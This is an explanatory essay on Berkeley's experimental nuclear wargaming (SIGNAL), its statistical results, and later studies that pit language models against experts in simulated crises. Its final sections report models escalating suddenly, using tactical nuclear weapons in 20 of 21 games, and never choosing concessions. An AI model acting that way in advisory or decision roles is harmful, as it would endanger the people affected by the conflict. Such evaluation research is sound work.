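# Andrew Reddie's experimental wargaming of nuclear escalation and AI at Berkeley

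## What is experimental wargaming, and how did it start at Berkeley?

A wargame is a game in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Armies and navies have used wargames since the nineteenth century to train officers and think through campaigns. Experimental wargaming grew out of them as a research method in the late 2010s. Researchers run the same game many times under fixed rules, vary one feature at random, and measure how it changes what the players do. Andrew Reddie, a scholar of public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop the method. He also helped build SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), an online game about nuclear weapons, with colleagues at Berkeley and two US national laboratories. He later founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies nuclear policy, military technology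 and AI.

### Why nuclear strategists play games

Modern wargaming began in Prussia, where an officer named Georg von Reisswitz built a map game and used data from the Napoleonic wars to model what each unit could do. Reddie tells the story in his lecture *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke made the game a regular part of Prussian training, and Lieutenant William McCarty Little brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in 1886. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, used wargames to study how to fight a limited war when either side might escalate to more violent or dangerous action, up to the use of nuclear weapons.

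A wargame needs players, rules, a scenario that sets out goals and resources, and a way to work out what each action does. In many games, a group of umpires called the white cell takes the players' orders, uses its judgment to decide the results, and sets the scene for the next round.

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, distinguish between wargames played for teaching, exploration and analysis. (Bethany Goldblum is a nuclear engineer at Berkeley and Reddie's most frequent co-author on the subject.) A teaching game makes an idea such as deterrence concrete for students or officers, or prepares an official for a job. Reddie likes the story, which he calls apocryphal, that Condoleezza Rice found her earlier wargames useful on September 11, 2001. In the story, none of them resembled the attacks, but she knew where her staff would take her and whom she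 would be talking to. In an exploratory game, experts talk through a scenario and discover what information or equipment they would want. An analytic game is designed to answer a specific question with data, and its designer cares more about what the researchers learn than what the players learn. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people keep interpreting exploratory games as though they were analytic.

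Nuclear strategists rely on games because they have little other evidence. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war with these weapons. Historians and political scientists have large collections of crises, including a well-known dataset of 482 between 1918 and 2016, but a question such as whether a new kind of warhead makes nuclear war more likely concerns events that have not happened. Mathematical models can handle imaginary events, but they require strong assumptions about what the players know and want. Most also include only two players, since the calculations get much harder with a third. In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) call this problem the complexity–scarcity gap, because the situations are too complex to model from first principles and there are too few historical cases to learn from.

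### What a single game cannot show

A traditional game also produces only one case. In the interview *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (McBrien, Reddie and Patja, 2024), Reddie recalled a think-tank game about Taiwan that had made headlines with a figure he remembered as 30,000 casualties. Some people online called the number far too low and others far too high. Reddie thought nobody could tell, because after one play, 30,000 might be the highest number the game would ever produce, the lowest, or the average.

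Playing the same game a thousand times would settle that much, but it would not identify a cause. To claim that a weapon raised the death toll, a researcher also needs games without that weapon for comparison. Series of games often don't allow this kind of comparison either. Goldblum and Reddie mention DEGRE, the Deterrence and Escalation Game and Review, whose organizers often changed the design between sessions, so nobody can attribute a difference in outcome to any particular change.

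Another difficulty is that the umpires, known as the white cell, decide what each order achieves, so the outcome can depend on who they are as well as on what the players do. Reddie considers sponsorship the most pernicious flaw. He describes designers who skewed games toward the results the paying agency wanted, sometimes to justify a decision it had already made.

### The proposal of 2018

In 2018, six researchers proposed an alternative in a paper in *Science* titled *Next-generation wargames*. Reddie, Goldblum and Michael Nacht were at Berkeley, and Kiran Lakkaraju, Jason Reinhardt and Laura Epifanovskaya were at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear arsenal. Drag-and-drop game software and cloud computing had made it cheap to run multiplayer games with many people. They argued that wargames combining these tools with the experimental methods of the social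 sciences could generate large bodies of data on human decisions, which other researchers could replicate and analyze statistically.

Experimental wargaming compares sets of games that differ in one respect. In Goldblum and Reddie's example, researchers test whether hypersonic missiles make the world less stable. Players have the missiles in one set of games, the treatment, but not in the other, the control, which is otherwise identical. Researchers assign players to the two sets at random so that the reckless or experienced ones don't all end up in the same set. If nuclear first strikes are then more common in the treatment games, the missiles are the only systematic difference that could explain it.

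Chance can still produce differences between the groups, which is why the method needs so many games. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in six of ten treatment games and four of ten control games. If those twenty results were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least that much about two times in three. With the same proportions in 200 games per group, or 120 against 80, a random split would produce a difference that large only about once in ten thousand tries. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. A significant difference can still be small, and it may exist only inside the game.

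The team worked out the remaining requirements in later papers. Lakkaraju and colleagues say a game should be repeatable, controllable, instrumented, neutral and realistic enough for its question. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) defines a controllable game as one in which researchers can change one variable at a time. An instrumented game captures data as people play. Online, software can log every move and chat message, whereas a seminar game leaves notes of conversations that somebody must interpret afterward. To keep the game neutral, published rules replace the white cell and the experimenters keep their distance, but the game must also offer real alternatives to the behavior under study. If players could win only by using nuclear weapons, a high rate of nuclear use would show only the effect of the rules.

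A survey experiment can meet most of these conditions more cheaply. The researcher describes a crisis, varies one detail between respondents and asks what each would do. But survey respondents don't face an opponent, whereas wargame players spend an hour or more threatening, bargaining and dealing with each other's responses. This interaction is the main argument for running a wargame instead of a survey, and the Berkeley team meant to test that argument. Lakkaraju and Reddie's 2019 slides, *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*, describe a survey version of SIGNAL with no interaction between players, as a benchmark for the game.

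### Control against realism

The designers acknowledge that each gain in control makes a game somewhat less realistic. Reddie describes the job as balancing analytic usefulness, a realistic setting and engaging play. People told to play Red will caricature what they think Beijing or Moscow would do. SIGNAL's designers called the countries Orange, Purple and Green instead, which mostly prevents the caricature but also means players can't draw on what they know about actual countries. Dice make a game more fun, but they make it harder for the researcher to see what a player wanted. Complicated rules make a game more realistic, until players misunderstand something and start making odd moves.

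The choice of players involves the same trade-off. As Reddie says, no three-star general is going to play a hundred rounds of a wargame. Researchers who want large samples therefore recruit students and volunteers, who may not behave like the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis.

Lakkaraju and colleagues respond that they aim to detect a change in behavior when conditions change, and that players need not act as they would in the real world for this purpose, because both groups are playing the same game. This justifies comparing the groups, but it isn't enough to justify using the result in policy. Anyone who applies the result to an actual crisis has to assume that the treatment would push real leaders in the same direction as it pushed the players, and the experiment alone cannot establish that. Social scientists call this the problem of external validity, the degree to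 which a result from a game or survey holds in the real world. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the gap between experts and amateurs as a matter for further testing, which seems fair if someone does the tests.

### The Project on Nuclear Gaming

The Project on Nuclear Gaming, a consortium of Berkeley, Sandia National Laboratories and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, created SIGNAL. Vu (2019), in *Bringing out the science of wargames*, names Nacht as principal investigator, with Sheryl Hingorani of Sandia and Wes Spain of Livermore as co-principal investigators. Nacht, a professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy and former assistant secretary of defense, brought the laboratories in. Goldblum was a researcher in the nuclear engineering department, and Reddie, who did not run the project, was a doctoral candidate in political science. They explained the project to the public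 and later wrote the main paper on its results. Reddie is fifth of 23 authors on the 2022 account of how the team designed the game.

Sandia contributed its experience with games and systems analysis, and Livermore contributed its knowledge of weapons effects. Berkeley students wrote the online version under the guidance of Jonathan Whetzel of Sandia and had a prototype in four months. The team ran a tabletop version at Livermore in May 2018 and began collecting data from the board game that December, first at Berkeley and later at King's College London and the University of California, San Diego. The online game opened to the public in May 2019.

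The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, supported the game. The other money came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's record of *Next-generation wargames* lists the NNSA as sponsor, and the NNSA also sponsored the university consortium through which Berkeley took part. This funding is slightly awkward for a team that warns about sponsorship bias, because the team used SIGNAL to study whether low-yield and other tailored nuclear weapons, built for a particular effect, make nuclear use more likely. To guard against bias, they published the manual and the reasons for their design choices so that others could repeat or alter the study. Their results gave some support to critics of low-yield weapons.

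Reddie told Vu that four or five teams around the world were working on experimental wargames, and in his lecture he credits earlier work by Jacquelyn Schneider and Erik Lin-Greenberg. He said other teams had a handful of plays, while his could use SIGNAL to collect data from thousands of games. The actual count was about 500 online games when Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote in 2020, which is still far more than would be practical with seminar games.

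### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Reddie received his doctorate in 2019 and launched the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in 2022, within what is now the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, provided $1.86 million in seed money. Its page on the lab lists Reddie as head and Nacht, former homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano and law professor Chris Hoofnagle as faculty directors.

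AI was part of the lab's plan from the start. Its scholars had already worked with the State Department on how building AI into nuclear command and control might affect stability. In February 2023, according to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024), the lab held a workshop with OpenAI on confidence-building measures, the steps rivals take to avoid misreading one another. Its researchers have also written about export controls for AI and ways to test and certify AI systems. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended $100,000 for a bootcamp on red-teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) that Reddie led in summer 2025. In October 2025 the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (2025) announced a project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, to map the paths of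 US and Chinese AI development and the risks of escalation between the two countries.

A search of the web, news coverage and preprints up to December 2026 found no wargame experiment in which the lab tested the effect of AI by giving an AI adviser to some players but not to otherwise identical ones, although its researchers have raised the idea. In 2019 the SIGNAL team suggested using the game's records to train autonomous players, which could then play against humans or one another. Goldblum and Reddie wrote in 2023 that to judge the escalation risk of decision-support algorithms in nuclear command, researchers would have to compare games with and without them, but they offered this as an illustration of the method and reported no such games. Reddie's lecture lists play between humans and machines among the open questions, and in 2026 Panda and Reddie, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I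 Can't De-escalate*, discussed experiments that use language models, AI systems that produce text, as players.

Rautenbach (2025) noticed the same gap in *Play to prevent* and called on governments and funders to pay for experimental wargames on decision-support AI, meaning AI that advises a human who still makes the decision. His nearest example was a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command systems, which he noted was not an experimental wargame.

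## What did SIGNAL find about the use of nuclear weapons?

The SIGNAL team designed its game to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, and AI was not a variable. That argument dates from the 1950s and revived in 2018, when the US government announced plans for a new low-yield warhead, the W76-2. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) compared games in which the nuclear-armed players had only large weapons with games in which they also had tailored ones. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games either way. In a survey of 208 people on the same question, however, the tailored weapons roughly doubled the share who recommended a nuclear strike.

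### The argument over smaller weapons

Supporters of tailored weapons think they strengthen deterrence. If a country has only very large nuclear weapons, an enemy may doubt that it would use them in a regional war, and a threat to use a smaller weapon is easier to believe. The strategist Matthew Kroenig has argued that removing tactical nuclear weapons from Europe left Russia with many options for limited strikes, and that similar weapons on NATO's side might restrict those options.

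Critics have two main worries. The first is that a bomb that kills fewer civilians may look acceptable, and its use could weaken what the political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo, the moral norm against using nuclear weapons at all. The second is what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls the discrimination problem. A country that sees a missile coming can't tell whether the warhead is large or small, or even whether it is nuclear, and may respond as if it faced the worst case. Some critics add that a limited exchange would not stay limited.

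### How a round works

Three players lead the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagonal spaces. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, and Orange gets slightly better resources and a bonus point to compensate for having none. Small neutral states hold food, oil, iron or precious metals. These states make up about 17% of the map, but Letchford and colleagues found that players put 39% of their signaling tokens there.

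A game lasts five rounds, each with three phases, according to the *SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020). In the signaling phase, which lasts up to five minutes, every player places up to 12 tokens on hexes where they might act and lays up to eight action cards face down, at one coin per card. The color on the back of a card shows whether it is for building, conventional military action or a nuclear strike, but opponents can't see the specific action. Meanwhile, players chat, trade and make promises that the rules don't enforce. They can also bluff by placing tokens on hexes they don't intend to attack.

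If Green puts a token on one of Purple's cities and lays down a nuclear card, Purple can see that a strike is possible. Purple then has until the end of the phase to offer a deal or prepare to retaliate.

In the action phase, players take turns in random order, and each may use one card on one of their tokens or pass. The order is redrawn after each rotation, and the phase ends once all three players pass in the same rotation. Nobody can add cards or move tokens during this phase, so a player who prepared no retaliation has to wait for the next round. During upkeep, players collect income, give up any population they can't feed, and get all their cards back, including the nuclear ones.

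The game ranks players on three measures: how little of their home territory they have lost, how many resources and coins they hold, and how many towns, cities and bases they control. The player with the best overall performance wins.

The high-yield nuclear card destroys its target and two neighboring hexes for the rest of the game. The low-yield card destroys one hex. The electromagnetic pulse card disables infrastructure on the target and all the hexes around it, but only until the end of the round. (Reddie and Goldblum give different figures in a footnote, with six hexes for the high-yield card and one for the pulse. The six may come from the high-yield card's six possible blast patterns.)

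Some of these rules limit how well the game can test the wider argument. Nuclear strikes always succeed, whereas an infantry attack on a defended military base works 28% of the time. Letchford and colleagues priced nuclear weapons much like other arms and added no special penalty, so any norm against their use had to come from the players. This avoids building the answer into the game, but it makes for a weak test of the taboo argument, because players lose no points for killing civilians and so have little reason to value a weapon that spares them. The game is also only a partial test of the discrimination problem, because opponents can't tell a large nuclear weapon from a small one before it is used but can always tell a nuclear card from a conventional one.

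In the experiment, either both Green and Purple had tailored weapons or neither did, so the games also can't test Kroenig's argument about what happens when only one side has them.

### Who played

Anyone over 18 could log in. The team recruited through a Berkeley laboratory for social science experiments, social media, campus events and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) report in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that most recorded sessions came from paid participants, although about a third of players were unpaid members of the public.

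In *SIGNAL Post-Mortem*, Whetzel (2020) counted 900 games over six months, about 430 of them usable. Reddie and Goldblum analyzed 425 games, 209 in the control group and 216 in the treatment group. They required that each game have at least three complete rounds, that no player leave, and that every player complete a demographic survey.

Discarding half the games after random assignment could bias the results. For example, if tailored weapons made losing players more likely to quit, the remaining treatment games would be unrepresentative. The two groups are similar in size, which is mildly reassuring, but the article doesn't report how many games were lost from each. Many people also probably played more than once, since 900 games have 2,700 seats and Whetzel counted a little over 1,100 sign-ups, although computer players and team members filled some of the seats. The statistical models treat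 every game as independent, so the real uncertainty is likely somewhat larger than published.

### Almost no difference in the game

Reddie and Goldblum report their results as changes in log odds, which are easier to understand as numbers of games. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. In the control group, players used nuclear weapons in 152 games and did not in 57, which gives odds of 2.67. In the treatment group the numbers were 158 and 58, for odds of 2.72. That is 2% higher, and the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds is about 0.021, the coefficient in the article. These counts, and all those in the table, are calculated from the published coefficients.

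| Outcome | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) |
| Game: any nuclear use, last round dropped | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) |
| Game: high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) |
| Survey: any nuclear option recommended | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) |
| Survey: high-yield option recommended | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) |
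| Survey: nuclear option ranked first | 9 of 104 (9%) | 16 of 104 (15%) |

This null result doesn't show that tailored weapons have no effect, even inside SIGNAL. The 95% interval on the difference runs about 8 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a moderate increase or decrease in nuclear use. A 5-point rise would matter a great deal if it carried over to real crises, but the team would have needed roughly 1,200 games in each group, almost six times as many as it had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting one. Goldblum said of the game result in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that "we really can't say much" without more data.

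Players knew that the fifth round was the last, so a strike in that round carried no risk of later retaliation. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without each game's final round. The gap widened to about 5 points, and they suggest that tailored weapons may matter more once last-round effects are gone. That's possible, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. Dropping the last round also can't remove its influence on earlier rounds, because players knew it was coming. Most players didn't wait until the final round to use nuclear weapons, since only 41 of the 310 nuclear games had no nuclear strike before it.

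The authors also ran the analysis by player, using the 850 players who had nuclear weapons, but for nuclear use this seems to repeat the analysis by game. The coefficients are identical, and the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is exactly double apart from rounding. This would happen if the authors had copied each game's outcome to both of its nuclear-armed players. The only other explanation is that both nuclear-armed players used nuclear weapons in all 310 games where either did. Either way, the player-level result adds no independent evidence about tailored weapons, and its smaller standard error is misleading. In 2019 Reddie told SIGNAL Magazine, which has no connection to the game, that the unit of analysis was the game, not the player (*Researchers Add Data Science to Art of Wargames*).

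The analysis of first use does compare players, since only one player in each game can strike first. Women's odds of striking first were about 28% lower than men's, a statistically significant difference. Tailored weapons again made almost no difference.

### A large difference in the survey

For the survey, Reddie and Goldblum turned situations from the game into a three-part story. A rival plans a military base in a neighboring country, then an unidentified attacker launches a cyberattack, and finally the crisis escalates to a nuclear threat. Respondents advised their country's leader at each stage and could recommend as many military, economic and diplomatic responses as they liked. Reddie and Goldblum randomly varied which weapons the two countries had.

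About 33% of respondents recommended nuclear use at some point when both sides had only high-yield weapons. When tailored weapons were also available, 64% did. The difference is far too large to attribute to chance, but the article makes two errors in describing it. The text gives the coefficient as 1.136, but the table gives 1.316, which is consistent with the table's other figures. The authors also confuse odds with probability when they write that respondents with tailored weapons were about three times as likely to recommend nuclear use. The odds were 3.7 times as high, which corresponds to a rough doubling of the probability.

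The effect was also smaller for respondents' top-ranked recommendations. Sixteen respondents with tailored weapons ranked a nuclear option first, compared with nine without them, and the difference was not significant. Most people who added a nuclear strike to their list evidently preferred to do something else first.

Both schools expect tailored weapons to replace some use of larger ones, and the survey supports this. The share recommending a high-yield strike fell from 33% to 20%. (The authors describe this as half as likely, but only the odds halved.) But this drop was much smaller than the overall increase in nuclear use. Compared with the control group, 13 fewer people recommended a high-yield weapon and 33 more recommended some kind of nuclear weapon.

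Reddie and Goldblum also report substitution in the game, but the evidence is very thin. Players used high-yield weapons in 149 games in each group, and the difference in rates (71% against 69%) was not significant. Players used tailored weapons without also using a high-yield one in only about nine treatment games. Every nuclear weapon in the control group was high-yield, so the counts of games with nuclear use and with high-yield use should match for that group, but the coefficients imply 152 and 149. The three-game discrepancy is small for a sample of this size, but the apparent substitution effect is also only a few games.

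### Why the two methods disagree

The difference between the SIGNAL and survey results is probably real, even though the SIGNAL result is imprecise. If tailored weapons had raised the odds of nuclear use in SIGNAL by as much as they did in the survey, about 91% of treatment games would have involved nuclear use. The actual figure was 73%, and the gap is much larger than the margin of error.

One likely reason is that respondents could select as many options as they wanted, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options. A longer list can raise the share who choose at least one nuclear option, even if nobody has become more willing to use nuclear weapons. The weak effect on first choices fits this explanation. In the game, by contrast, each card cost money and used up a turn, and two opponents could retaliate.

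The game's high rate of nuclear use may also have hidden an effect of tailored weapons. Players had several rounds and multiple nuclear cards, and a single strike by either nuclear power made a game count as nuclear. Tailored weapons could have changed the number of strikes or made the first one come earlier without much changing the number of games counted as nuclear.

Another possibility is that SIGNAL's tailored weapons weren't very useful. Letchford and colleagues gave each nuclear card a close conventional equivalent so that players wouldn't feel forced to use a nuclear one. Players used the conventional missile strike more than the low-yield nuclear card it resembles, and neither card ever fails. Electromagnetic pulses accounted for just under 4% of nuclear use. The experiment can't show much about the effect of weapons that players mostly ignored.

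The game and the survey differed in several ways at once, so any of these explanations could be right. The comparison shows that the choice of method matters, but not why. A fairly inexpensive survey could test the menu explanation by giving both groups the same number of nuclear options. Until then, the survey's 31-point effect is a poor basis for predicting what leaders would do, since it largely disappeared when people played against opponents and faced the consequences of their decisions.

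### Can the public stand in for experts?

Five RAND researchers objected to the project before the main results were in. Their letter to *Science*, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), responded to the Berkeley and Sandia proposal of the year before. According to Popular Science, they argued in part that data from the general public wasn't useful, because understanding behavior in international conflict takes players with expertise in geopolitics. *Science* printed their exchange with the proposal's six authors. Reddie later told Popular Science that he wasn't sure the RAND team was wrong, but that "it's a testable theory" and they had no data to support it.

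This is a reasonable reply, but it applies equally to the assumption that the public is an adequate stand-in for elites. As evidence for that assumption, Reddie and Goldblum cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and the public. They also report that SIGNAL games differed only negligibly when more of the players had a degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or a background in national security.

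Each additional player with national security experience raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use in a game by about 40%, a statistically significant effect. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had odds of striking first about 26% lower than other players, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tested six characteristics in several models, so one or two apparent effects could easily arise by chance. The estimates are also imprecise. For players who had worked in national security, the odds of striking first could plausibly have been from 30% lower to 60% higher than for other players.

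These categories also don't isolate the people RAND had in mind. A yes-or-no question about work in national security groups junior analysts with former cabinet officials, and players reported their own knowledge of nuclear issues. SIGNAL did reach some military players. *Experimental Wargaming for Examining Strategic Impact of Emergent Capabilities* (Whetzel, 2020) mentions an event for Global Strike Command at Barksdale Air Force Base, but the 2023 article doesn't report separate results for military players.

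The more serious gap is that none of the published models estimates the effect of tailored weapons separately for experts and amateurs. The team tested whether people with different backgrounds use nuclear weapons at different rates, but its case for using public players depends on whether tailored weapons push both groups in the same direction. With so few experienced players, separate estimates would probably have been too imprecise to be much use anyway. A Stanford team later recruited more national security experts, but for a different game, and to compare them with language models.

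## How do language models play compared with human experts?

The fullest comparison between language models and national security experts comes from Stanford University. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 experts and three OpenAI models the same simulated crisis over Taiwan. Depending on the model, there was no significant difference from the experts on 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions. There were clear differences on the rest, some of which made the models more aggressive. All three models have long been superseded. Researchers have since tested newer ones in simulated nuclear crises, but without human players for comparison, and the best later comparison with people used MBA students.

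The Stanford authors, including Jacquelyn Schneider, cite the 2018 proposal by Reddie and his colleagues as background to their method, but nobody from Berkeley took part.

### Two moves in the Taiwan Strait

Players act as deputy cabinet officials who advise the US president. In the 2026 scenario, the United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles, China rehearses an invasion, and a US carrier strike group sails toward the strait. Boats of China's maritime militia crowd the American ships and harmlessly fire light weapons at a helicopter. The American commander holds fire, then asks for permission to use a new AI-enabled defense system. The system can pick targets and either fire on them itself or leave the firing to a human. It is 25–30% more effective when it works alone, but no crew has used it in a crisis.

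The president gives the players three priorities, in order: protect the lives of US service members, minimize damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

In the first move, each team can recommend any combination of seven orders, from holding fire at all costs to firing at nearby Chinese vessels. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon had been in tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and whether its crew had basic or thorough training.

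The second move starts from the same event whatever the team recommended. The president has approved the weapon, and a destroyer connected to the weapon has killed Chinese fishermen on the militia boats. The researchers also randomly assigned China's reaction. In some games China claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and in others it calls for calm and its boats withdraw. Teams then choose among 14 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an invasion.

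The second move is fixed, so the games can be compared with one another, but no team faces the consequences of its own advice and no opponent reacts to it. In that respect, the Stanford game is more like a survey that groups answer after a discussion than like SIGNAL.

### One model writes the whole team

The experts came from universities, the military, intelligence agencies and government, and played in 48 teams of four or five on average. (In the proceedings abstract of October 2024, Lamparth and colleagues reported 107 experts. The larger number comes from a later version of the paper.)

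Humans and models played separate games. For each simulated game, one model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o) received the briefing and the backgrounds of six imaginary players. It then wrote the whole team's conversation, about 1,050 words per move, and the team's choices. For each configuration, the researchers ran ten such teams through all eight combinations of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese behavior, for a total of 80 games.

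The prompt told the model to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave, so the study measures how well a model imitates a committee. A model might answer differently if an officer asked it for its own recommendation.

### How much agreement is there?

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often experts and models chose each action. They also classified actions as aggressive or de-escalatory and checked whether teams that were aggressive in the first move remained aggressive in the second.

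| Players | Actions with no significant difference from experts | Aggressive in move two after aggression in move one | Aggressive in move two after de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The researchers describe the first result as considerable agreement, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 18 percentage points either way for an action that half the teams choose. The study had at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 25 points or more. If 50% of expert teams and 65% of simulated teams ordered the same action, it would probably count as a match. To show agreement, the researchers would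 have to decide in advance how small a gap is unimportant, perhaps 10 points, and then show that the true gap is very likely smaller. For common actions, 48 teams are too few to do this even if the models imitated the experts perfectly.

The evidence for the differences is stronger. Chance alone would produce about one false difference in 21 comparisons, and the team found 5, 11 and 12.

A second piece of evidence for agreement is a plot that reduces each game's 21 choices to a point on a plane. Humans and models overlap there, and a set of random answers lies apart. This is an easy test to pass. The method chooses the plane to separate the groups as well as possible, and because one group is random, much of the separation may be between random and considered answers. Any player who understood the briefing would fall on the same side as the humans and models.

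Responses to the treatments matter more for experimental wargaming, since a researcher who replaces people with models needs the models to react to a change as people would. China's behavior affected the choices of the experts and of all three models. The weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of them, and crew training affected only GPT-3.5. The experts' null results are weak evidence of agreement, because splitting 48 teams in two leaves about 24 on each side, enough to reliably detect only an effect of around 40 points. Accuracy or training may well have had smaller effects on the experts that this study couldn't detect.

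### Where the models departed from the experts

In the first move, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets while a human decided whether to shoot. A team that makes both choices avoids shooting first but brings a new and untested weapon into the standoff.

In the second move, all three models favored a surge in defense production. They otherwise had little in common, so a government that tested one would have learned rather little about the others. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to call up the civilian reserve, GPT-4 to gather domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o to launch clandestine operations. GPT-3.5 was also the most confrontational, ordering fire on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models.

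Lamparth and colleagues ran the games with and without the president's priorities. With them, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 didn't order fire more often, but it chose each of two orders to hold fire 24 points less often. GPT-4o chose one of those orders 10 points less often. Lamparth and colleagues call GPT-3.5's shift dangerous, but it could also be a fair reading of the priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last. The experts always had the priorities, so nobody knows whether the priorities affected their choices in the same way.

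Changing the imaginary players' ages, careers and genders made no significant difference to how the models played. The researchers then described everyone on a team as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", and again found no significant difference in either move. This is perhaps the most damaging result for anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for human players. The null result is informative because a team of pacifists should differ from a team of sociopaths by far more than the study's margin of error. A researcher who wanted to know whether generals and students react differently to a new weapon, as RAND's critics of SIGNAL suspected, could not have found out by describing generals and students to these models.

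### Teams that hardly argue

The simulated conversations were poor. Each imaginary official typically spoke once, made a short statement and agreed with the others. Only the accuracy of the AI weapon produced some debate. Telling the models that players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't help, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as "farcical harmony." GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected later models to improve further.

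Models were less aggressive when they stated the team's choices with no dialogue than when they wrote a discussion first. With dialogue, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression and GPT-4o tended to exceed it, while all three chose more actions in total than the experts did. The researchers settled on the length of the dialogue after seeing these results, when they already had the human data, so the resemblance between the models and the experts is partly a product of that choice.

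They acknowledge that their classification of responses as aggressive is subjective. Twelve of the 14 responses in the second move count as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and maintaining a military posture that preserves the status quo. So a rate near 100% after an aggressive first move is not very alarming. How much a restrained first move lowered the rate is more informative. The rate fell by 29 percentage points for the experts and 26 for GPT-4, but by only about 13 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o.

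### Nuclear crises with only models

Lamparth and Schneider also worked on an earlier and better-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which every player was a model. Eight copies of one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model summarized the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, others with no conflict.

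All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario began peacefully. Arms races were common, but nuclear strikes were rare. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models included GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. It had no human comparison group, so it can't show that people in the same role would have escalated less.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tried the same idea with much stronger models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

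Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal and the action didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the move.

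At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. The rates per player were lower, at 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from lower levels of escalation. Accidents may also account for some of the tactical strikes.

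The models also never chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The rules, which SIGNAL's designers would not have considered neutral, gave the models little reason to back down. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game.

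Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but he had no human comparison group either. History is a poor substitute for one, because people used nuclear weapons in most SIGNAL games even though no state has used one in war since 1945. Payne's game and SIGNAL differ too much to compare their rates directly, but high rates are evidently not unique to models.

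### Deadlines and single questions

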